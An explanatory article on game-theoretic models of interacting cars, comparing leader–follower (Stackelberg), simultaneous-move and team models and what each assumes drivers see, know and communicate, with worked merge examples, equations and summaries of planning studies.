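# Stackelberg and simultaneous-move models of interacting cars, and what they assume about communication

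## Why model two cars as a game, and what can "communication" mean in it?

Stackelberg and simultaneous-move models describe mathematically what two drivers do when they want the same stretch of road. Both come from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to an action and a follower observes it and responds. In a simultaneous-move game, each driver chooses without seeing the other's current choice. Some engineers instead use a team model, in which both cars follow the joint plan that best serves a shared objective. Engineers use these models to plan how automated cars move among human drivers, and traffic researchers use them to explain how people merge, change lanes and cross junctions. To choose between the models, they have to decide what each driver can see or know about the other, and what the two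 can agree on before acting.

*Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) defines road users as interacting when their behaviour appears to reflect the possibility that both intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future. Merging onto a busy road is a standard example. *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section* (Kita, 1999) began this line of work. It treats the merging car and the car already in the lane as two players, each of which forecasts the other's action and chooses its own best action.

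### Why a fixed forecast fails

Suppose a car on a slip road is running out of lane. Another car is travelling beside it at a steady speed, and there is room to merge in front only if that car's driver slows down. An automated system could handle the merge by forecasting where the other car will go and then planning a path that avoids it. Most existing systems work in this order, according to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025).

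The forecast stays the same whatever the merging car plans to do. If the planner assumes the lane car will hold its speed, it predicts a collision for every plan that merges in front, so the merging car drops back. The lane driver might have braked on seeing the other car move across, but this is never tested, and the lane car carries on as forecast. In heavy traffic, the same reasoning applies to each following car. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, describes the results as cars that never get to merge on a highway or get stuck at four-way stops.

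A more sophisticated prediction of the human driver does not necessarily help. One of the predictors in *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021) assumes that the human pursues their own goals and expects the automated car to hold its speed. This models the human in more detail than predicting that they will keep their current speed, but the planner still optimises against a fixed prediction.

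*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents a planner that relies on the other driver's reaction and contrasts it with one that treats the human as a moving obstacle. The obstacle-avoiding car merges behind the human, while the car that anticipates the human's braking merges ahead. Dragan reports that the reaction-aware planner earned significantly higher reward than the obstacle-avoiding one in a driving-simulator study. Higher reward for the automated car does not mean a better outcome for the person who had to brake. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) points out that selfishness was not a problem with the older planners, because they always planned to stay out of people's way.

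The gain also depends heavily on the traffic. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two planners that choose from the same kind of candidate paths. One assumes that surrounding cars keep a constant velocity, and the other repeatedly adjusts each car's expected path to the others'. In 30 simulated lane-change scenarios where a trained neural network controlled the traffic cars, the adjusting planner scored 70.03 against 63.40 (higher is better). On a large set of mostly routine scenarios, it scored slightly lower, 87.36 against 88.53. When the traffic cars in the lane-change scenarios followed simpler rules instead, a variant of the adjusting planner led by less than half a point. Modelling cars as a game is therefore useful mainly when they compete for road space, which they don't do in most driving.

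Models of human drivers have the same weakness. They assume that the modelled driver responds to others, who do not respond in turn. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) call this the one-way interaction assumption in *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions*. They consider it reasonable for car-following, where the car in front rarely adapts to the car behind, but not for merging. They argue that combining two one-way models does not solve the problem, because neither modelled driver has any belief about what the other will do next or how to influence it.

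### The merge as a game

A game has players, actions and rewards. Here the players are the two drivers, each a person or a piece of software, and each can either go or yield. A reward (also called a payoff or utility, or a cost when the driver minimises it) is the number that a modelled driver tries to maximise. It usually combines several terms. Distelzweig and colleagues, for instance, sum a penalty for colliding or coming too close, a term for progress and a term for comfort.

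The rewards below are illustrative. In each cell the merging car's reward comes first and the lane car's second.

| | Lane car goes | Lane car yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Merging car goes** | −10, −10 | 4, 1 |
| **Merging car yields** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

If both cars go, they collide. If the merging car goes and the lane car yields, the merging driver gets in before the merging lane ends and the lane driver loses a little speed. If the merging car yields and the lane car goes, the merging driver merges behind the lane car, which takes longer. If both yield, they waste time waiting for each other.

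This is a general-sum game, meaning that the players' rewards are neither identical nor exactly opposed. Both drivers want to avoid a collision and would rather settle the order than hesitate, but they disagree about who should go first. This mix of shared and conflicting interests is typical of traffic. Markkula and colleagues note that game-theoretic studies of traffic very often tie the payoff to order of access, with a collision as one bad outcome among several.

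A best response is the action that gives a driver the highest reward, given what the other driver does. If the merging driver goes, the lane driver gets −10 by going and 1 by yielding, so yielding is the best response. If the merging driver yields, the lane driver gets 3 by going and 0 by yielding, so going is best. Likewise, the merging driver's best response is to yield if the lane driver goes (1 against −10) and to go if the lane driver yields (4 against 0). Neither driver has an action that is best whatever the other does, so each one's decision depends on the other's.

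A planner with a fixed forecast that the lane car will go yields and gets a payoff of 1, even if the lane driver would have given way to a car that was plainly coming across, in which case it could have gotten 4. The opposite mistake is much worse. A planner that expects the lane car to yield, and goes, gets −10 if that driver is looking at the radio. An engineer who has to choose between the two errors therefore has good reason to prefer the overly cautious one.

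A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. In symbols, if $u_i$ is driver $i$'s reward, $s_i^*$ that driver's choice and $s_{-i}^*$ the other's, then

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*)$$

for every alternative $s_i$ and for both drivers. "Merging car goes, lane car yields" passes the test, since the merging driver would fall from 4 to 0 by yielding and the lane driver from 1 to −10 by going. "Merging car yields, lane car goes" passes too. The other two cells fail, because in each of them at least one driver would do better by switching. So the merge has two equilibria in which each driver picks a definite action, and the equilibrium condition alone does not determine which of them the drivers will reach.

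Real drivers do more than pick "go" or "yield" once. They choose how hard to brake and how far to edge over, and they keep choosing. Engineers capture this by replacing the single action with a sequence of accelerations and steering inputs, and the single reward with a sum over time. In Dragan's formulation, adapted here to the merge, the merging car's total is

$$R_M(x^0, \mathbf{u}_M, \mathbf{u}_L) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_M(x^t, u_M^t, u_L^t),$$

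where $x^t$ is the state of the road and both cars at step $t$, and $u_M^t$ and $u_L^t$ are the inputs of the merging car and the lane car. The lane driver's best response becomes a whole sequence, the $\mathbf{u}_L$ that maximises $R_L$ for a given $\mathbf{u}_M$. The earlier complaint about forecasting is easy to state in this notation: the planner puts one fixed $\mathbf{u}_L$ into the sum, when the real $\mathbf{u}_L$ depends on $\mathbf{u}_M$.

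Plans made several seconds ahead are unreliable, so planners usually work with a receding horizon. They plan the next few seconds, carry out only the first step, then observe the traffic again and replan. In Distelzweig and colleagues' system, each plan covers four seconds and the car replans ten times a second, so the merging car may start towards the gap, find after half a second that the lane car has not slowed, and fall back.

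None of this shows that people solve such a game in their heads. Dragan doubts that they do, because the full game is too hard to compute and can have many equilibria. She thinks it would be a poor account of everyday decisions even without those problems. Siebinga and colleagues add that people do not reliably maximise anything, and they propose modelling drivers as keeping a plan until it feels too risky. These are fair objections to the game as a description of how people think, but they do not rule out using it to express that each driver's best move depends on the other's.

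### Four meanings of "communication"

Siebinga and colleagues also say that game theory does not allow communication between the players. Sadigh and colleagues, whose planner relies on a modelled human response, call its behaviour "communicative", although their model contains no messages. The two groups use the word differently. Siebinga and colleagues' claim is too strong for game theory in general, since economists have long studied games in which players send messages, but it is fair to many of the driving games, which have no messages. Distinguishing four things clears up much of the confusion.

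Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, distinguish the models by whether a player can observe the other's current action before choosing. In a simultaneous-move game neither player can, while in a sequential game one player acts first and the other can observe that action. Drivers in a simultaneous-move model can still see the other car's position and speed, but not the decision the other driver is making at that moment. Yoo and Langari (2020), in *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes*, point out that a Stackelberg leader is the player who chooses first, whatever the cars' positions on the road.

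**Knowing the other's reward.** A merging driver who sees the lane car's speed perfectly may still not know whether its driver is in a hurry. Dragan's general formulation allows for this by not assuming that the two players know each other's reward functions. For the merging experiments, her group supplied this knowledge in advance using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain recorded driving. Knowing the other driver's reward does not determine what that driver will do, because both drivers could know the whole payoff table and still not know which of its two equilibria they were heading for.

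Communication can mean receiving a signal of intent, which tells the other driver what the sender means to do or wants done. Markkula and colleagues describe work that borrows from the philosophy of language and treats signals in traffic as acts such as requesting (speed up, please) or promising (I will let you in). A promise may or may not bind the sender. An indicator is cheap talk, a signal that carries no penalty to send and does not bind the sender, since the driver can switch it on and still stay put. A commitment is a choice that its maker cannot or will not revise after the other driver has seen it. A car already halfway across the line, with no room left to brake, is close to being committed whether or not its indicator is on.

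**Agreeing on a joint plan** means that both drivers accept the same plan and carry out their parts of it. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) places this in cooperative games, where vehicles coordinate, for example by radio, to improve a shared outcome. Non-cooperative games assume that vehicles act independently and may not share or trust each other's intentions. If the two cars chose the plan with the highest total reward, the merging car would go first, for a total of 5 instead of 4. But the lane driver would then get 1 instead of 3, and could understand the proposal perfectly and still decline it.

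### Implicit and explicit signals

Traffic researchers also distinguish implicit from explicit communication, a distinction that cuts across these four. Implicit communication is information about intent carried by a vehicle's motion, such as slowing down or edging forward. Explicit communication consists of signals sent to inform others, such as indicators, headlight flashes, gestures and radio messages. Markkula and colleagues warn that the exact definitions have varied from author to author. This is understandable, because a driver who brakes early may be trying to tell the other car to go, or may be slowing down without meaning to signal anything.

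When the merging car edges towards the line, it gives the lane driver information and also changes the positions of the cars, and therefore the rewards of everything either driver might do next. A flash of the headlights changes only what the other driver believes. Because motion affects rewards directly, a model without any messages can still produce behaviour that looks like signalling. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports a planner that inches forward at an intersection to see whether it can go, or reverses so that the other car will go first. Both manoeuvres came from maximising reward against a driver who responds, without a rule written for either.

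Human drivers also seem to rely on motion. Lee and Domeyer's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions* summarises a study of motorway lane changes in Germany that used drivers' verbal diaries. Implicit cues, such as longitudinal and lateral movement, made up 42% of the communication, and explicit cues, such as indicators, made up 13%. The remaining 45% was context, such as the spacing between vehicles, which nobody sends. Because the figures come from drivers' own accounts, they would omit any cue drivers used without noticing. Even so, a model that includes motion and spacing but not indicators covers most of what these drivers described.

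The standard forms of the main model families differ as follows. Researchers have built variants of each that relax some of these assumptions, most often that drivers know each other's rewards.

| Model | Sees the other's current choice | Knows the other's reward | Receives a signal of intent | Agrees on a joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous-move game | No | Yes, both drivers | No | No |
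| Stackelberg game | Follower only | Leader must; follower need not | No separate signal; the leader's action is itself a commitment | No |
| Team model | Not needed | One shared reward, known to both | Not needed | Yes, assumed from the start |
| Game with explicit signals | Depends on the order of moves | Varies | Yes, binding or cheap talk | Not unless added |

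## How does a leader–follower model work, and what must the follower see?

A Stackelberg model settles the merge by fixing the order of moves. The leader works out how the follower would respond to each possible action, then picks the action whose response leaves the leader best off. With the merging car as leader, this gives two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

$$\mathbf{u}_L^*(x^0,\mathbf{u}_M)=\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_L} R_L(x^0,\mathbf{u}_M,\mathbf{u}_L)$$

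$$\mathbf{u}_M^*=\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_M} R_M\big(x^0,\mathbf{u}_M,\mathbf{u}_L^*(x^0,\mathbf{u}_M)\big)$$

In the upper line, the lane driver chooses the inputs that earn the highest reward, given the merging car's inputs. The lower line is the merging car's problem, with the lane driver's response substituted for $\mathbf{u}_L$. Unlike a fixed forecast, that response changes with the merging car's plan, so the planner has to solve the lane driver's problem again each time it adjusts its own plan. Lin and Tian count this nested optimisation as a drawback of the method.

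Sometimes two responses are equally good for the follower but very different for the leader, so the model must specify which one the leader expects. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2019) define the standard game so that the leader expects the response that is worse for the leader. The merge table has no such ties.

### Who leads decides who goes first

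In the payoff table, if the merging driver leads and goes, the lane driver's best response is to yield, and the merging driver gets 4. If the merging driver yields, the lane driver goes and the merging driver gets 1. The merging driver therefore goes, and the payoffs are (4, 1). When the lane driver leads and goes, the merging driver yields and the lane driver gets 3. If the lane driver yields, the merging driver goes and the lane driver gets 1. The lane driver therefore goes, and the payoffs are (1, 3). Both outcomes are Nash equilibria of the table, and the driver who moves first gets the one they prefer.

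This works only if the drivers agree about who leads. If both think they are leading, each goes and expects the other to yield, and both get −10. If both think they are following, each waits for the other to go, and both get 0. In this game, a driver who claims the lead goes and a driver who leaves it to the other yields, so the four combinations of roles reproduce the four cells of the payoff table. The model therefore can't determine who goes first unless something outside the game determines who leads.

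Li and colleagues use right-of-way rules to decide which car leads in a model of junctions without signals or signs. When both cars are inside the junction, the one nearer its exit leads; otherwise the one nearer the entrance leads. If the distances are too similar for drivers to tell apart, the car on the right leads. If that doesn't settle it, a car going straight leads a turning car. When no rule applies, both cars act as followers and drive cautiously.

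The rules for who leads can also be circular. When four cars arrive together on the four arms of an intersection, each one leads one neighbour and follows another, so all of them may stop. Li and colleagues observe that human drivers usually break such a deadlock by edging forward, so their simulated cars do the same at random. This mostly works, but most of the collisions in their simulations happened because two or more stopped cars edged forward at the same moment, each acting as a leader.

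### The planner of Sadigh and colleagues

Sadigh and colleagues' 2016 planner makes the automated car the leader. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the method as an approximate solution of a Stackelberg game. Dragan, one of its developers, prefers to say that the person simply responds rationally rather than playing a game, so the planner controls one car directly and the other through its driver's responses. The equations are the same either way. Below, the automated car is the merging car and a human drives the lane car.

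The researchers first learn the human's reward from demonstrations, by inverse reinforcement learning. They write it as a weighted sum,

$$r_L = \mathbf{w}^\top \boldsymbol{\phi}(x, u_M, u_L),$$

where $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ lists features of the driving and $\mathbf{w}$ holds the weights to be learned. Stefansson, Fisac and colleagues, in *Human-robot interaction for truck platooning using hierarchical dynamic games*, reuse weights from this work. The features they list for the human driver include staying in lane and on the road, keeping close to a reference speed, avoiding large control inputs and keeping clear of other vehicles. Experimenters can also supply the reward themselves. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), participants saw a score while they drove, and the automated car assumed that they were trying to maximise it.

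On the road, the planner starts with a candidate plan for its own car. It computes the human inputs that would maximise the learned reward against that plan, and then asks which small change to the plan would raise its own reward. The gradient that answers this has two parts:

$$\frac{dR_M}{d\mathbf{u}_M}=\frac{\partial R_M}{\partial \mathbf{u}_M}+\frac{\partial R_M}{\partial \mathbf{u}_L}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_L^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_M}$$

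The term $\partial R_M/\partial\mathbf{u}_M$ is the direct effect of changing $\mathbf{u}_M$ on the automated car's reward, with the human's behaviour held fixed. The product after it is the influence term, which multiplies how much the human's response would shift by how much that shift would change the automated car's reward.

To find the shift, the planner uses the fact that the human's reward is flat at the human's best response, meaning that a tiny change in $\mathbf{u}_L$ neither helps nor hurts. (This holds as long as the human is not already at a limit such as maximum braking.) When the automated car's plan changes, the human's response has to move to wherever the reward is flat again. Differentiating that condition gives

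$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_L^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_M}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2 R_L}{\partial \mathbf{u}_L^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_L}{\partial \mathbf{u}_L\,\partial \mathbf{u}_M}.$$

A small invented example shows the effect of the influence term. Let $a$ be how sharply the automated car moves across and $b$ how hard the human brakes. The human dislikes both braking and braking too little for the move, so $R_L=-b^2-(a-b)^2$. The best response is $b^*=a/2$, so each extra unit of $a$ produces half a unit of braking. The automated car has a comfortable sharpness of 1 and gains from the human's braking, so $R_M=-(a-1)^2+2b$. If the planner ignores its influence, it chooses $a=1$. If it includes the influence term, it chooses $a=1.5$ because a sharper move makes the human brake harder. Its own reward rises from 1 to 1.25, while the human's falls from −0.5 to −1.125.

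The automated car replans in this way after every step, looking half a second ahead, according to Stefansson and colleagues.

### What the studies with people measured

Sadigh and colleagues found in a simulator that the response model scored higher on the automated car's own reward than an obstacle-avoiding planner. They also designed rewards to produce particular effects on the human driver. To get a driver to change lanes, for example, the automated car blocks two lanes so that the driver moves to a third. They report that the car could produce the intended effects.

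In the 2018 version, Sadigh and colleagues no longer treat the learned reward as certain. The planner infers the person's driving style or attention from their actions, and it can choose its own actions to prompt more informative responses. This active probing significantly outperformed passive observation.

These studies support the claim that people respond to the automated car in ways a planner can exploit, but they provide much less evidence about how people arrive at those responses. A driver who brakes on seeing the car already crossing the line produces the same result as one who foresaw the move, so a measure based on the automated car's reward cannot distinguish them.

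### How motion comes to look like a signal

When the planner reverses the car at an intersection, a human driver would probably take this as an invitation to go first, but the planner does not represent anything the driver might believe about its intentions.

The designers give the automated car a higher reward if the person crosses first. The person's modelled reward includes a penalty for getting close to the other car, which discourages crossing in front of it. If the automated car reverses, the distance grows and the penalty shrinks, until the person's best response changes from waiting to crossing. The planner selects reversing because it leads to the outcome with the higher reward. Dragan explains that backing up works as a signal because it makes it safer for the person to go.

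The planner gains nothing from flashing the headlights, because a flash changes neither driver's reward. Even in the 2018 version, the automated car inches forward to learn what kind of driver the human is, but the modelled human never tries to work out what kind of car it is facing.

### What the follower has to know

The human's response in these equations, $\mathbf{u}_L^*(x^0,\mathbf{u}_M)$, depends on the whole sequence $\mathbf{u}_M$, so the human's braking now can depend on the steering the automated car will apply at the end of its plan. To respond like this, a real driver would have to know that whole plan and treat it as fixed.

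This amounts to assuming that the automated car has announced its plan. The announcement is one-way, because the human neither announces a plan in return nor drives to influence the car's plan. It is truthful, because the human responds to the same plan that the car is evaluating. It is also binding, because the human doesn't allow for the car changing its plan. Since the human already knows the plan, they don't need to know the reward behind it.

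No car makes such an announcement, but over a short enough horizon its momentum makes its motion almost as predictable as an announcement would. In Stefansson and colleagues' model, a car can accelerate or brake at up to 2.5 metres per second squared. If a driver expects another car to keep its speed but it accelerates at that limit, the driver's prediction of its position is off by about 0.3 metres after half a second and about 31 metres after five seconds. A driver who can see the other car's speed therefore nearly knows its plan for the next half second, at least along the road, but would have to be told its plan for the next five seconds.

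The plan probably doesn't bind the automated car even in the short run, since the car discards most of it and replans after the first step. Safety systems weaken the commitment further. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally* (2023) describes a driving-simulator experiment in which an automated car and a human driver meet at a T-junction with yield signs on both roads. If the automated car decides not to stop and the human doesn't stop either, the automated car makes an emergency stop. This is needed for safety, but a driver who knew about it would have less reason to give way.

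### Overconfidence over longer horizons

Half a second is too short to plan an overtake or to see that a lane is about to end. A longer horizon could help, but it requires assuming that the human knows the car's plan further ahead. Stefansson and colleagues warn that this may cause overconfident driving. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that the planner treats the human as a pure follower, who accommodates the car's future path and never tries to influence it. They consider it hardly realistic for a driver to observe or exactly predict that path beyond a very short horizon.

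They tested the objection in simulation by lengthening the planner's horizon to two seconds and giving it several starting guesses, so that a poor search could not explain a failure. In an overtaking scenario, the automated car still ended up behind the human. When the simulated human drove at a constant 24 metres per second and ignored the automated car, the automated car had to brake abruptly to avoid a collision. At each step it had predicted that the human would accelerate as hard as possible to get out of its way.

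Their alternative splits the problem in time. For the first half-second, the planner uses a detailed model of both vehicles and still assumes that the human can predict the car's path. For the next five seconds, it uses a simplified model in half-second steps, in which the human sees the current positions and speeds and the automated car's current action, but not its later ones. The human remains a follower, but responds to one step at a time instead of a whole plan. Game theorists call this a feedback Stackelberg game because each action depends on the current state.

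The planner solves the longer game backwards. Starting from the last step, it considers every state on a grid and every action the automated car could take there. It works out how good each response would be for the human, assigns the responses probabilities and averages its own reward over them. It keeps the best action and its value, then moves one step earlier and uses those values as the reward still to come. The result is a table $V_M$ of how promising each state is for the automated car, which the short-range planner adds to the end of its own sum:

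$$R_M=\sum_{t=0}^{h} r_M(x^t,u_M^t,u_L^t)+V_M(x^h)$$

Fisac and colleagues computed the more detailed of their two tables, which covers about 227,000 states, in advance. Cars on real roads would need such tables for many different situations.

The probabilities also relax the assumption that the human responds perfectly. The human chooses action $a_L$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q_L}$, where $Q_L$ is the action's value to the human and $\beta$ is the planner's confidence in its model. In the merge table, with the merging car leading and $\beta=1$, the lane driver almost certainly yields if the merging car goes, so going is worth almost 4. With $\beta=0.1$, the lane driver fails to yield a quarter of the time. Going is then worth about 0.50 and yielding about 0.57, so the merging car yields even though it is the leader. Fisac and colleagues found the same pattern in their overtaking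 scenario, where the automated car overtook with $\beta=1$ and stayed behind the human at values below 0.3.

The automated car used the table of values to complete a difficult merge and an overtake that the short-range planner could not. But when the researchers put the influence term back into the short-range part, the car tried to merge before it had passed the human, and collided, so they concluded that it was better to leave the term out. Their short-range planner therefore alternates between improving the car's plan and updating the human's response, holding the response fixed while it improves the plan. In the invented example above, this procedure settles at $a=1$ and never reaches $a=1.5$.

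These few scenarios with a simulated driver show that the assumption can cause a crash, but not how often it would on a road. Stefansson and colleagues tested the approach in a driving simulator with a human driver, who could cut in between the trucks of an automated four-truck convoy. They kept the known-plan assumption for the first half-second, because the interval is short, and used the feedback game after that. The trucks opened a wider gap when the driver needed one to escape a head-on collision and discouraged cutting in otherwise. When they planned only half a second ahead, the trucks largely failed to distinguish the two situations.

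### Selfish leaders

Even with a correct model of what the human can see, an automated car can still drive inconsiderately, because its planner optimizes whatever reward its designers choose. In one version of Fisac and colleagues' overtake, the car first drives up close behind the human because the model predicts that the pressure may make her change lanes. In the 2022 experiments with a displayed score, the researchers rewarded the automated car for avoiding collisions and for holding back the human's progress along the lane.

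Fisac and colleagues reply that solving the game does not itself make a car aggressive, because designers can include other people's comfort and safety in the reward. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* gives this a definite form. It works with costs, so lower is better, and adds a courtesy term to the automated car's own cost:

$$C_M = C_M^{\text{self}} + \lambda\,\max\{0,\; C_L - C_L^{\text{alt}}\}$$

Here $C_L$ is the human's cost under the automated car's plan, $C_L^{\text{alt}}$ is the human's cost in some alternative situation, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to courtesy. The automated car is penalized for making the human worse off than in the alternative but not rewarded for making the human better off. The researchers chose this asymmetry because people tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

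In the merge table, suppose the lane driver would get 3 if the merging car were not there. If the merging car leads and goes, the lane driver gets 1, a loss of 2, so going is now worth $4-2\lambda$ to the merging car. Yielding causes the lane driver no loss, so it is still worth 1 to the merging car. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.5, the merging car prefers to yield, even though as leader it could still go first.

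The simulations in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* show a more gradual version of this. As $\lambda$ rises, the automated car leaves a larger gap when it merges in front of the human, so the human brakes less. When both cars start slightly faster, the courteous car merges behind the human instead. The researchers also fitted the model to recorded human driving, and adding the courtesy term brought its predicted paths significantly closer to the real ones.

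How courteous an automated car is depends heavily on what its designers compare the human driver's situation with. An engineer could defend any of three comparisons as courtesy: with an empty road, with a road where the automated car does everything it can to help, or with one where it carries on as before. In one simulated junction, the human wants to turn right and the automated car is coming straight on from the left. Under the first two comparisons, the automated car slows down and lets the human go. Under the third, it goes first, since the human would have had to wait for it anyway.

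The courtesy term does not change the assumption that the human follower knows the automated car's plan, because the car computes the human's inconvenience from the same modelled response to that plan. If the human does not foresee the merge and brakes late, the car will have underestimated the inconvenience it causes.

### Followers who cannot see the leader's action

Even the feedback game lets the follower see the leader's current action before responding. Li and colleagues reject this because drivers take time to react: a driver can observe what another car does at one time step and respond only at the next. Their follower therefore does not respond to the leader's action at all. It considers the worst thing the leader might do for each of its own actions, then picks the action whose worst case is least bad:

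$$u_F^*=\arg\max_{u_F}\;\min_{u_A} R_F(x,u_A,u_F)$$

where $F$ is the follower and $A$ the leader. This is a max–min strategy. The leader knows that the follower reasons this way, works out the cautious action and chooses its own best response to it.

When the lane car is the follower in the merge table, its worst payoff is −10 if it goes and 0 if it yields, so it yields. The merging car expects this and goes, giving payoffs of (4, 1). Reversing the roles gives (1, 3). These outcomes match those of the standard Stackelberg game, even though the follower here does not see the leader's move.

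In the standard Stackelberg game, the leader has an advantage because its choice of action controls the follower's response. A max–min follower does the same thing whatever the leader does at that moment, so edging forward cannot make it yield any sooner within the step. Li and colleagues point out that their model is the same with the labels swapped, so that the leader is cautious and the follower knows the leader's action. In their model, the advantage goes to the driver who may assume the other is being careful, whichever of them moves first. Both drivers need to share the right-of-way rule that lets one of them assume this.

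Li and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each combination of junction type and number of cars. With two or four cars at three-way and four-way junctions, every car got through within a minute without a collision. With ten cars at a five-way junction, 84% of runs succeeded. With six cars at a four-way junction, 3% of runs failed, compared with almost half under an earlier method in which cars used a payoff table to choose between stopping and going. The new model also includes vehicle dynamics, right-of-way rules and a way out of deadlocks, so the improvement does not come only from the max–min strategy.

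In those runs, every car followed the same rules. In a separate test, one car used a different model that ignored right of way. When a car with priority was waiting for someone else, this car mistook it for a cautious driver and went ahead of it. The waiting car adapted and let it through. This avoided a crash, but the car that should have led became the follower.

*TSC* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the idea of responding to a leader, but the follower predicts the leader's action instead of seeing it. In TSC, short for topology-conditioned Stackelberg coordination, simulated vehicles learn to drive by trial and error without sending each other messages. Each vehicle uses what it can sense to estimate which neighbours it should give way to. It treats these neighbours as leaders and predicts their next actions, since it cannot observe them in time. During training, the predictions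 feed into the network that evaluates how well the vehicle is doing. They do not feed directly into the network that steers the vehicle, which relies on the vehicle's own observations.

In a simulated motorway merge with eight vehicles, Zhang and colleagues recorded collisions in 0.03% of time steps. Removing the leader–follower part raised this to 0.78%, and assigning priorities at random raised it to 1.11%. Random priorities were worse than having no leader–follower part in three of the four road layouts tested, so when vehicles cannot see each other's choices, a wrong idea of who leads can do more harm than having none. An older method, in which a central controller assigned priorities and passed on the leaders' actual actions, had collisions in 0.24% of time steps in the same merge. The two systems differ in too many other ways for this to show that predicting a leader's action is better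 than being told it. Prediction was also unusually easy because every vehicle ran the same learned policy, whereas a car on the road may have to predict a human driver.

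## How does a simultaneous-move model work, and how do drivers settle on the same outcome?

A simultaneous-move model has no leader. Each driver plans against the plan they expect from the other, and the model predicts a pair of plans in which both expectations are correct. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) lists lane merging, unprotected turns and roundabouts as situations that suit it. When the two drivers have separate rewards, the conditions for a Nash equilibrium are

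$$\mathbf{u}_M^*\in\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_M} R_M(x^0,\mathbf{u}_M,\mathbf{u}_L^*),\qquad \mathbf{u}_L^*\in\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_L} R_L(x^0,\mathbf{u}_M^*,\mathbf{u}_L).$$

In the Stackelberg equations, the merging car's problem contained the lane driver's response, which changed with $\mathbf{u}_M$. In the simultaneous-move model, it contains a single plan, $\mathbf{u}_L^*$, which the merging driver treats as fixed. This is like planning around a fixed forecast, except that the forecast must be the lane driver's best response to the merging car's plan. A planner therefore has to find the two plans together.

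The drivers also have to avoid hitting each other. Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2021), in *ALGAMES*, draw a circle of radius $r$ around each car and require that the circles never overlap:

$$\lVert p_M^t-p_L^t\rVert\ \ge\ 2r\quad\text{at every step } t,$$

where $p_M^t$ and $p_L^t$ are the cars' positions. This constraint applies to both drivers' problems. If neither driver can improve their reward without breaking it, the pair of plans is a generalised Nash equilibrium.

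A shared constraint doesn't determine how much each car moves to avoid the other. Suppose two cars travelling side by side need one more metre between them, and both drivers dislike moving sideways. If the lane car moves 0.3 metres, the merging car has to move 0.7, and neither can do less without breaking the constraint. The same is true of every other split, so there is a continuous range of equilibria. Le Cleac'h and colleagues found such a range in their driving simulations, and the main directions of variation within it favoured one car at the expense of the others. Their solver picks one equilibrium by applying the same penalty to both cars for violating the constraint. In the example, drivers who dislike swerving equally would each move half a metre. If the lane driver disliked the same swerve four times as much (with dislike growing with the square of the distance), the lane car would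 move 0.2 metres and the merging car 0.8. The researchers interpret the equal penalty as a kind of fairness, but it comes from the algorithm, and a human driver in the next lane has not agreed to it.

### Finding an equilibrium

The simplest search method is iterated best response. It holds one car's plan fixed, optimises the other's, then swaps, and stops when neither plan changes. Fisac and colleagues' short-range planner works this way. In the merge table, if the first guess is that the lane car goes, the merging car's best response is to yield. The lane car's best response to that is to go, so the search stops. If the first guess is that the lane car yields, the search stops with the merging car going first. The starting guess determines which equilibrium the search finds. The search also has to update one car's plan at a time. If both cars start by going and update at the same time,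 both switch to yielding, then back to going, and the search never ends.

When drivers take turns choosing whole trajectories, each turn requires solving a full planning problem. Le Cleac'h and colleagues note that the conditions under which this method converges are not well understood, and their own solver was 4 to 10 times faster on a test problem.

Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, update all the drivers' plans together. They use the fact that a game is easy to solve exactly if the equations of motion are linear and each player's cost is quadratic. Driving games rarely meet either condition, so their method solves a series of approximations:

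1. Guess how each driver will behave and simulate the resulting motion.
2. Around that motion, replace the equations of motion with linear ones and each driver's cost with a quadratic one.
3. Solve this approximate game exactly, working backwards from the last time step.
4. Move part of the way from the old strategies towards the new ones, then simulate again. Stop when the strategies settle.

After each round, driver $i$ has a rule of the form

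$$u_i(t)=\hat u_i(t)-P_i(t)\,\delta x(t)-\eta\,\alpha_i(t).$$

Here $\hat u_i$ is the input from the last simulation, $\delta x$ is how far the cars are from their simulated path, and $P_i$ sets how strongly the driver corrects for that distance. The term $\alpha_i$ is the change in input calculated by solving the approximate game, and $\eta$ is the fraction of that change the method applies. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues often use a fraction as small as 0.01, because the approximation is accurate only near the simulated path and larger steps often make the method diverge.

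The method may still not converge from every starting guess. When it does converge, it finds an equilibrium of the last approximation, which is not always an equilibrium of the original game. It is fast, though. In a simulated junction with two cars and a pedestrian, it found a solution from scratch in under 0.25 seconds on a 2017 laptop. Replanning took under 50 milliseconds in a collision-avoidance test on hardware.

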